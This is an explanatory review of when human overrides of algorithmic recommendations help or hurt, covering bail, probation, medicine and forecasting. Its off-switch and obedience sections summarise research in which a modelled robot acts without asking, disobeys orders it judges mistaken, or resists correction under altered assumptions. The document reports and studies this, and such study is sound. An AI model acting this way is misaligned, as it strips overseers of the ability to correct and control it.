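# Human overrides of algorithmic decisions: whether they are usually worse, and how an accountability review would test it

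## What an override is and what "worse than the algorithm" can mean

An override is a human decision that departs from what an algorithm recommended. Courts, probation offices, hospitals, lenders and sales departments use software that proposes a decision for each case, which a judge, probation officer, physician, loan officer or planner may change. Supporters of allowing overrides argue that no score captures everything about a person, and that someone who has investigated the case may have found what the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the opposing concern that discretion brings back the biases and mistakes that led organisations to adopt algorithms.

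Researchers have compared professional judgment with statistical scoring for more than sixty years. Research on overrides themselves is newer and more limited, and it often uses the same terms for different things.

### Recommendations and overrides

A *recommendation* is the decision an algorithm proposes for a case before any person changes it. In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The algorithm computes a risk score from recorded facts such as age and earlier arrests, then recommends release if the score is below a cut-off and detention if it is above. In sales forecasting, the recommendation is a number, and the override is the number the planner replaces it with.

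A judge makes a *harsh override* by jailing a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and a *lenient override* by releasing a defendant whom it recommended detaining. One kind can be far more common than the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a recommendation for either signature release or cash bail in a random subset of hearings. When the judge received the recommendation, the decision was more lenient than the algorithm advised in 17.1% of cases and harsher in 7.4%. In the other hearings, the judge's decision differed from what the algorithm would have recommended in about 30% of cases, but these disagreements were not overrides because the judge had no recommendation to overrule.

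The direction of an override also matters in forecasting, where people adjust a forecast up or down. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, cites evidence from four supply-chain companies that downward adjustments improved accuracy more than upward ones.

A second distinction is whether an override comes from a rule or from a person's judgment. US federal probation officers score each person under supervision on 15 predictors, and the total, from 0 to 18, places the person in one of four risk levels. Officers may then move the person to another level. A *policy override* follows a standing rule for a class of cases, which in this system covers sex offences, persistent violence, severe mental illness and young people with long criminal records. A *discretionary override* rests on the officer's judgment of the individual case, such as a worry about drug use, and requires a written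 justification. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people and found that officers overrode the risk level of 10.6%, nearly always upwards. About half of these overrides were discretionary.

Mixing overrides required by policy with discretionary ones would make it hard to judge the officers. If a rule sends every person with a sex offence to the highest level and most of them never reoffend, the rule is at fault. A reviewer also can't trust the label in the file. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) used text-mining software on the written reasons for 3,121 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary, and found that 45% gave a reason the policy already covered.

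*Private information* is what the person knows about a case that the algorithm has no data on. For example, an emergency physician has talked to the patient, and a bail judge reads a description of the charges that isn't used in the score. Such information may not help to predict the outcome. For Angelova and colleagues, private information includes aggravating risk factors in a pretrial report, which help to predict misconduct, and features of a defendant's appearance, which do not.

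### Ranking and threshold

Suppose an algorithm orders 100 defendants by risk and recommends releasing the 80 with the lowest scores. The order is the *ranking*, and the cutoff between release and detention is the *threshold*. A judge who releases only the lowest 70 has overridden ten recommendations without disputing the ranking. She is willing to jail more people in exchange for fewer missed court dates. The people she releases will probably miss court at a lower rate than the algorithm's 80, but this doesn't show that she predicts risk better than the algorithm, because the same algorithm with a stricter threshold would have released the same 70 people.

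Another judge might also release 80 people but swap five of the algorithm's choices for five others. She disagrees with the algorithm about who is risky. Only this kind of disagreement tests predictive skill, and her predictions may prove better or worse than the algorithm's.

Angelova and colleagues separate the two motives by holding the release rate fixed. For each judge they take the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people she released. They then estimate the rate that the algorithm would have produced had its threshold moved until it released the same share of defendants. In symbols:

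ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

A judge who differs from the algorithm only in where she sets the release threshold has a ΔM of zero. A positive value means her ranking is worse than the algorithm's, and a negative value means it is better. If 18% of the people she releases commit misconduct, and the figure would have been 16% had the algorithm released the same share of people, her discretion raises the misconduct rate by two percentage points.

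Data cannot determine where the threshold for "high risk" should be. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, treats this as a normative choice, because a lower threshold catches more future offenders but also jails more people who would not have offended. So a reviewer who finds that a judge "did worse" than the recommendation purely because she jailed more people has found a difference in values.

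In practice, the two are harder to separate than the bail example suggests. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) models radiologists as differing in both preferences and skill. According to *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of that study from Microeconomic Insights, radiologists appear to regard missing a case of pneumonia as worse than treating a healthy patient, which leads the less skilled among them to diagnose more patients. Their lower threshold partly compensates for their poorer ranking of patients.

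The comparison also assumes that the person is trying to predict the same thing as the algorithm. Bail law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, judges may legitimately weigh retribution and deterrence as well, so a sentence that departs from a risk score need not be a prediction.

The usual measure of a ranking is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. At 0.70, if one randomly picks a defendant who missed court and another who appeared, the one who missed court has the higher score seven times in ten. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful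 for comparing risk levels before and after officers have changed them. Plain accuracy is a worse guide because, where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that always predicts no reoffending is right more than 95% of the time but useless. However, AUC does not account for how much harm each mistake does, which matters a good deal.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To judge an override one needs its *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened had the person followed the recommendation. Sales forecasting often makes this easy. If the software forecasts 400 units, the planner changes it to 500 and customers buy 430, the original missed by 30 and the override by 70. (It is less easy when the forecast itself moves sales, as when a low figure sets off a marketing campaign.)

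A bail decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether she would have missed it if released. This is the problem of *selective labels*. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved.

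After a lenient override, a court can see whether the released defendant is arrested, but after a harsh one it can't see what the detained defendant would have done if released. A court that scored its judges only on visible outcomes would count every release that ended in an arrest and miss every needless detention.

An *accountability review* is a retrospective audit that compares the results of overrides with what following the algorithm would have produced, and reports the findings to someone who can act on them. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of the harms forecasts can cause, relays a simple version for business, in which a company records each correction a manager makes, keeps the original forecast, and compares both with the real figure when it arrives.

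### Three comparisons

Studies of whether people or algorithms decide better often compare different things. Some compare a person working alone with the algorithm alone. Others compare a person who has seen the algorithm's recommendation with the algorithm alone. A review of overrides needs a narrower comparison, between the person's decision and the recommendation in the overridden cases only.

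An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows how far the results can diverge. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, report its accuracy figures for two of the tasks:

| Task | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person who sees the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

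On hotel reviews, unaided people trail the algorithm by 18 percentage points, but people who see its recommendation trail it by only 4. On birds, unaided people beat the algorithm by 8 points, and people who see its recommendation beat it by 17.

Nothing in the table describes the overridden cases directly, but arithmetic links them to the last column. Wherever the person accepts the recommendation, the two decisions are identical, so any gap across all cases must come from the overrides:

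gap across all cases = share of cases overridden × gap within the overridden cases

If participants had overridden the algorithm on a fifth of the hotel reviews (an invented figure), a 4-point loss overall would mean a 20-point loss among the overrides. The algorithm would have been right in 60% of those cases and the person in 40%. Dividing the overall loss by the override rate works for any measure that adds up over cases, such as errors or money. It doesn't work for AUC, or for the bail comparison at a fixed release rate, because that comparison moves the threshold and so changes the recommendations.

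A person who is less accurate than an algorithm when working alone can still improve on it by overriding it. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases and a physician working alone would be right in 70. When she sees the algorithm's recommendations, she follows 90 and overrides ten. She is right in seven of those ten, and the algorithm would have been right in the other three, so together they get 84 cases right. Her overrides help because she mostly chose cases the algorithm got wrong. Managers at a UK healthcare company seem to have been somewhat selective in this way. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a series of studies which found that they were good at picking out inaccurate statistical forecasts to revise.

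Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, make the point with a small model. An outcome Y depends on a recorded fact X, an unrecorded fact U and chance:

Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm has only X and uses it precisely. The expert has both X and U, but she notes only whether each is positive or negative, and she adds some noise. An example of such noise is the finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Under some distributions of these quantities, the algorithm predicts much better than the expert, even though her prediction contains information about U that no algorithm restricted to X could provide.

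Alur and colleagues then looked for this pattern among emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients whose recorded data were nearly the same, randomly swapped the physicians' admit-or-discharge decisions within pairs, and checked whether the real decisions fitted the outcomes better than the swapped ones. The real decisions did fit better, which suggests that the physicians used information missing from the recorded data, although the standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. Alur and colleagues present having such information as a necessary condition for people and algorithms to do better together, but physicians who have it may still override in the wrong cases.

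Seeing the recommendation also changes the person's judgment. In Dane County, disagreement fell from about 30% of cases to about 25% once the judge had the recommendation, so the remaining overrides came from a partly persuaded judge. How unaided people compare with the algorithm is still a fair clue to how they will do with its recommendations. Across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with recommendations tended to beat the algorithm where they were already better without it, and to fall short of it where they were worse. A particular hospital or court may differ from these experiments.

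### Four readings of "often worse"

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) cites growing evidence that people with access to recommendations often make worse decisions than the recommendations alone would have produced. Many of the interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* express a similar view, that adjusting a forecast usually does more harm than good. "Often" and "usually" could refer to overrides, decision-makers, the total effect over all cases, or fields of work.

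The first three meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same overrides. Suppose a hospital algorithm recommends admission or discharge for 1,000 patients. Ten doctors each override ten recommendations to admit and send the patients home. Ninety of these patients stay well, and each of those overrides saves the hospital $1,000. The other ten patients come back gravely ill, and each costs $15,000 more than prompt admission would have. Two of the doctors sent all ten of these patients home.

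| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight doctors | 80 | 0 | +$80,000 |
| Two doctors | 10 | 10 | −$140,000 |
| All ten | 90 | 10 | −$60,000 |

Nine in ten overrides were right, and eight in ten doctors did better than the algorithm, but the hospital still lost $60,000, or $600 per override and $60 per patient. Whether the doctors' overrides were "usually worse" therefore depends on the measure. It also depends on how much a mistake costs. If each failure had cost $8,000, the same hundred overrides would have saved $10,000. For this reason, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the Dane County study, allow the two kinds of error to have different weights, so that a needless demand for cash bail can count for more or less than a release that ends in a new arrest.

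The count of doctors should also be read with care because ten overrides per doctor are very few. A doctor who is wrong one time in ten has about a one-in-three chance of making no errors in ten overrides, so some of the eight may have been lucky. Studies of decision-makers need many cases per person and should ideally report the average effect alongside the count. Angelova and colleagues report both, finding that 90% of bail judges underperformed the algorithm and that misconduct rose by 2.4 percentage points on average.

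"Worse in most fields" is the loosest reading, because it depends on which fields researchers have studied and how finely those fields are divided. The literature on criminal risk assessment, for instance, comes overwhelmingly from the United States. Results also vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues compare people working with an algorithm against the better of the person or algorithm alone, and estimate that about 98% of the variation among their results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Counting fields also gives a field with a few dozen overrides a year the same weight as one with many thousands, and it doesn't help the invented hospital decide what to do about its two doctors.

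## When an override should help and when it should hurt

### The broken leg

The best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so the observer should disregard the formula and predict that the man will stay at home.

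Dawes, Faust and Meehl returned to the case in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they spoil more predictions than they correct. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

Much of the problem is that broken legs are rare. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a broken leg and the formula is right about the other 990. An observer spots nine of the ten, but she also sees a "broken leg" in 5% of the ordinary cases. She makes nine good overrides and about fifty bad ones, so the formula would do better without her even though she is very good at recognising broken legs.

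Meehl also addressed a broader defence of overrides, that every case is unique. He quoted the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport thought that full knowledge of the delinquent's life would show whether he was certain to reoffend or certain to go straight. Meehl agreed that cases are unique, but this doesn't help an official identify which delinquents will go straight. If she predicts that all of a hundred such delinquents will reoffend, she is right 80 times, and she can only do better with evidence that identifies some of the other 20. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing, against many objections, that the choice between the two methods was a real problem that needed study.

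### The share of overrides that must be right

Suppose a right override gains G compared with following the recommendation, and a wrong one loses L. If a share p of overrides are right, then

average gain per override = p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, more than half of the overrides must be right for overriding to help. In the hospital example above, the break-even share was 15/16, or about 94%, so doctors who were right 90% of the time lost money. With the cheaper mistakes, the break-even share fell to 89%, and the same doctors saved money.

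Harsh and lenient overrides usually have different break-even points. If a court counts a new arrest as three times as bad as a needless detention, a judge's lenient overrides must be right more than 75% of the time to do more good than harm, because a wrong one leads to a new arrest and a right one only avoids a needless detention. Her harsh overrides need to be right more than 25% of the time.

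Suppose there are 100 cases with two possible decisions each. The algorithm is right in 80, a person working alone would be right in 70, and they disagree in 30. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The algorithm is right in ten more cases than the person, and that difference can only come from the disagreements, so it must be right in 20 of them and the person in 10.

| What the person overrides | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Cases decided correctly |
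|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| All 30 disagreements | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 6 chosen disagreements | 4 | 2 | 82 |
| Only the 10 in which she is right | 10 | 0 | 90 |

If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good, a person who is less accurate than the algorithm always loses by overriding at every disagreement, because she is right in fewer than half of them. She gains by accepting the algorithm's decision in most of them. In the third row, two thirds of her six overrides are right, which is above the break-even share of one half, although she also leaves six of the algorithm's mistakes uncorrected. If a wrong override did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the break-even share would be 75% and the same overrides would do net harm.

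How much she could add depends on how different her mistakes are from the algorithm's. If the algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases, she is right in 70, and they disagree in only 10, then the algorithm is right in all 10 and no override can help. If they disagree in 50 instead, she is right in 20 of those, and overriding only in those 20 would get all 100 cases right. A person who reads the same file as the algorithm and makes the same mistakes can add little, even if she is very experienced.

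### Private information against noise

A clue can be real but too weak to justify an override. Suppose the formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that the man goes to the cinema (all the figures here are invented). If a broken leg is a hundred times as common on nights when he stays at home as on nights when he goes out, seeing one changes the odds to 9 to 100, or a chance of about 8%, and the observer should override. If looking tired is twice as common on nights at home, the odds become 9 to 2, which still leaves an 82% chance that he goes. An observer who predicts a night at home because the man looks tired has used real private information but made the prediction worse.

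People can also count a clue twice, as when a judge detains a defendant because of his earlier arrests even though the risk score already includes them.

Vivid events distort judgment in a similar way. Suppose a judge releases a man who then commits a crime that makes the newspapers. One case hardly changes the reoffending rate among the hundreds of similar people she has released, but for some weeks she may jail defendants she would have released a month earlier. Decisions are also influenced by things unrelated to the case, like the football results in Louisiana. An override helps when the private information behind it outweighs these distortions, which it did not for most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

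### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

Psychologists found a way, called *bootstrapping*, to separate an expert's consistent policy from the variation around it. They showed an expert many cases, recorded her predictions, and fitted a weighted sum of the cues to those predictions. Because the weights came from her judgments and not from the actual outcomes, the model captured only how she usually weighed the cues. They then compared both the model's predictions and the expert's with what happened.

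Models built to imitate individual people's judgments were usually more accurate than the people themselves. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. The models were more accurate than 26 of the 29 psychologists they imitated. In a study by Wiggins and Kohen, psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and every one of them was less accurate than his or her own model.

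Dawes's explanation is that the model keeps the expert's policy and drops the inconsistency, such as a harsher view of a case that happens to follow a very good one. If the part of her judgment that the model leaves out has no relation to the outcome, the correlations obey a simple rule:

r(expert, outcome) = r(model, outcome) × r(expert, model)

Suppose a model of an expert's judgments correlates 0.5 with the outcome, and her judgments correlate 0.8 with the model. Her own predictions then correlate only 0.4 with the outcome, provided that whatever the model leaves out of her judgment is noise. If it also leaves out broken legs, meaning rare but decisive facts that she knows, she can beat the model, because it lacks her private information.

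The people in these studies had no private information to use, because Goldberg's psychologists saw only the test profile and the Illinois students saw only the ten measures. Their results are good evidence that people are inconsistent when they weigh recorded facts, but much weaker evidence about a physician who has examined the patient. Dawes likewise limits his general conclusion about clinical and statistical prediction to cases where both use the same codable inputs.

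Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some highly skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models beat the officers they modelled. The result can therefore depend on how the analyst prepares the input data.

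Even a model with no fitted weights can predict well. Dawes compared ways of predicting how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate their psychology graduate students. The admissions committee's average rating correlated 0.19 with the faculty's rating. A regression on test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.38, and adding the three with equal weights correlated 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also rejected the applicants it rated lowest, so nobody could see how they would have done. This selective labels problem probably makes the committee look worse than it was.

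Dawes concludes that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the doctors' coded observations did predict survival. This suggests that when a kind of private information comes up often enough, an organisation could have staff record it as an input to the algorithm instead of overriding the algorithm's decision. Overrides would then be for facts as rare as the broken leg.

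### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers have also asked when a machine designed to serve a person should let her overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take an action whose benefit to a human, U, is uncertain to the robot and may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

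If the human always blocks harmful actions and allows beneficial ones, the robot never loses by waiting, and it expects to gain whenever it thinks the result could be either good or bad. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which a robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the benefit to her is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, with an average benefit of 30, and otherwise nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

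If Rob is more confident and puts the benefit between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Alice's veto adds only half a unit. Neth then assumes Alice gives the wrong answer with a small probability. If that probability exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

That seems an absurdly high standard, but it follows from the break-even condition for overrides. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of deferring to a human who makes mistakes. Their result can take this form:

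value of asking − value of acting = P(bad and blocked) × G − P(good and blocked) × L

Here G is the average harm that a correct block prevents, and L is the average benefit lost when a block is mistaken. The difference is positive when the share of blocks that are right exceeds L/(G + L). In the second hotel example, a bad booking harms Alice by 5 on average and a good one benefits her by 45, so more than 45/50, or 90%, of her refusals must be right. Because she would like the hotel nine times in ten, an error rate of 1.2% makes about a tenth of her refusals mistaken. The observer who saw too many broken legs had the same difficulty, because when the machine is usually right, even a small error rate makes a large share of overrides mistaken.

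Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also allowed for human error. In their version the human errs more often when little is at stake, and the robot's estimate of the benefit follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The value of deferring is then

σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(human reverses the robot's choice)

Responsiveness measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its benefit rises. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the off switch were pressed at random. Deferring therefore helps when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track the benefit well. Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that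 when the human is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty gave the machine more reason to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

### What obedience costs

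*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. One robot does whatever she says. Another estimates what she wants from all her past orders and takes the action that best fits that estimate, even if it differs from her latest order.

If the second robot has a correct model of her and uses the information optimally, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and the two behave identically only if she never errs. In simulations, the second robot gradually stopped following her mistaken orders. The more erratic she was, the longer it took to learn from her orders, but the more it eventually gained by disobeying. This is another example of bootstrapping, because the robot infers a stable policy from her variable judgments and acts on that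 policy.

The advantage can disappear when the robot's model omits something the human cares about. Milli and colleagues removed features from the model in simulations and found that the robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A broken leg is an example of such a missing feature. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because it made the robot more obedient and the robot still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed.

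Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard against missing features in the robot's model. The robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether its model would have led it to obey if it had seen no other orders. A correct model should nearly always lead it to obey. If the robot's model often didn't, something was probably missing, and the robot went on obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

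### How far the theory carries

These results are theorems and simulations about simple games, and several of their assumptions are doubtful. The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the case for deferring relies on the machine having a correct model of human preferences, although one purpose of an off switch is to protect people when the designers have got that model wrong. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to three other assumptions can lead the machine to resist correction: that the game happens only once, that the human is rational, and that asking for her feedback does not reduce the payoff. In the second hotel example, asking would no longer help if it reduced the payoff by more than half a unit.

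Neth adds that deferring to someone differs from learning from them. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, listening would never leave it worse off on average. A binding veto can leave Rob worse off, because it must obey even an answer that is probably mistaken. Organisations face a similar choice between treating a physician's opinion as evidence and letting her overrule the algorithm. But Neth is not reassured by a machine that listens and then decides, because its decisions depend on its prior beliefs, which may be as hard to get right as its goals.

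The original game also gives the human all the relevant information, which is rarely true of people who overrule algorithms. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side some private information. In their example an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether it suits the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the user knows which version she has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

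| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has the old version and agree if she has the new one, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, since the worst result of running it is a loss of 1. So even a perfectly rational user should not have a veto over every case here. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side has all the information the other has, it can safely make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, who should decide depends on the case, and giving the human more information can reduce how often the machine should defer.

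A person may also fail to step in when she should because the machine has information she lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, and values a safe retrieval at +430 and a hazardous one at −840. Stopping the robot would be the better choice only if the chance of a hazard exceeded 430/(840 + 430), or about 34%, so she reasonably lets it go ahead, and the load falls. If she knew that the robot asked for a check only when it had detected a hazard, she would know to stop it when it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 in this example, far less than the 840 loss it would prevent.

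## Head-to-head comparisons of human and algorithmic judgment

The off-switch models assume an error rate for the human. To measure how accurate people are, researchers have had people and formulas judge the same cases separately, then compared both sets of judgments with the actual outcomes. In most of these studies, the person never sees the formula's answer and so has nothing to override.

### Meehl's count

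The earliest comparison may date from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a follow-up of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. His formula tallied how many of 21 recorded facts about each parolee, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Prison psychiatrists had access to the same facts and gave their own opinions. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of excerpts from Meehl's book, gives the results for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, slightly better than the tally's 76%, but their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists could also skip cases they considered doubtful, while the tally had to cover everyone.

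By 1954 Meehl could find between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a tie because the original study had a statistical error (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

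Some of the gaps in accuracy between human and algorithmic predictions were large. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, and she set the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier studies. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct outcome group out of five, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's figure is, if anything, too high, because the staff's predictions probably influenced the later ratings of how patients had done.

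Nearly all the studies Meehl counted were about predicting success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. He thought it too early for a general verdict and wanted research on which situations suit each method.

### The meta-analyses

Grove and four colleagues later searched for every comparison published in English since the 1920s that dealt with health or human behaviour. Their full report appeared in 2000, and Grove and Meehl summarise it. They found 136 studies, covering outcomes such as medical diagnosis, parole violations, job success and bankruptcies, and took the median difference between person and formula in each. They counted a study as a win for either side only if the difference was about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct, or between correlations with the outcome of 0.57 and 0.50.

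By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies (47%), people did better in 8 (6%), and the other 64 showed no clear difference. *Evidence-based decision making* (Mata, 2026) puts the formula's average advantage at about 10%. The eight studies in which people did better had no field or profession in common. This disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel. They attributed the eight results to chance and to the extra information clinicians often had.

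Nearly half the studies were ties, so "formulas beat experts" is a loose summary of this evidence. But a study in which the formula was right 58% of the time and the clinician 50% would also have counted as a tie. Grove and Meehl argue for using the formula when the two tie, because it usually costs less. Meehl once calculated that a decision made in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as one made by a supervised clerk applying a formula. But they give a counterexample from their own field, where a commercial computer report on a personality test cost $30 and most clinicians could interpret the test themselves for less than that in wages.

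Ægisdóttir, White and Spengler (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research, and in the most rigorous subset, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The size of the advantage varied with what was being predicted, the setting, the type of formula, and how much information the practitioners and the formulas each had.

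For hiring and admissions, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 17 studies with 25 separate samples. The experts usually knew the job and the organisation well. These are the average correlations between each prediction and the later outcome:

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
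| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula had the better raw figure in 24 of the 25 samples, though by no more than 0.02 in two of those. In the exception, a study of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted achievement better than test scores and college grades did.

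Some of those raw figures overstate the formula's accuracy because analysts tested the formula on the same people they had used to choose its weights. Weights chosen this way partly fit quirks of that group. One formula in the collection reached a correlation of 0.82 in a sample of only 35 people. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. Under the stricter correction, which estimates how a formula would do on new applicants, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform it on any of them.

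### Were the comparisons fair?

Meehl himself objected that the experts may have been poor ones. He complained that readers knew too little about the clinicians in his studies, one of whom was described only as a Bavarian physician. Averages could also hide a few excellent judges, and only five of his studies scored each clinician separately.

In Melton's study, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 first-year students after interviewing them for up to an hour. Eleven counsellors did worse than a formula that used one test score and high school rank. Three did better, but by margins that could easily have been luck. The counsellors were still graduate students. In a 1936 comparison at Harvard, the three participants from the dean's office presumably knew freshmen much better, and the formula came second out of four, with only small differences among them.

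Coming first in a study is weak evidence that a person is more skilled than the others, because someone will come first even in a group of equally good guessers. An organisation that wants to exempt its best performers from the algorithm would have to show that the same people also do best in later cases. Experience is a weak guide to who those people are. Grove and Meehl found that it made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against formulas, and Mata cites a later meta-analysis in which more experienced clinicians were only slightly more accurate (by about 0.15 standard deviations).

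A second objection is that researchers withheld information experts normally use. This is a fair criticism of the bootstrapping experiments, in which judges saw only a list of scores, but it applies poorly to the wider literature. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and in none did the formula use more information than they had.

Sarbin's 1943 study of 162 students at the University of Minnesota shows how little the extra information could help. The formula again used only an aptitude score and high school rank. The counsellors had both of these, plus other test results, an interest inventory, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and a personal interview. Their predictions of women's grades correlated 0.69 with the real ones, against 0.70 for the formula. For men the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. (Meehl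 treated the difference for men as too small to be significant in 1954, while Grove and Meehl called it significant in 1996.)

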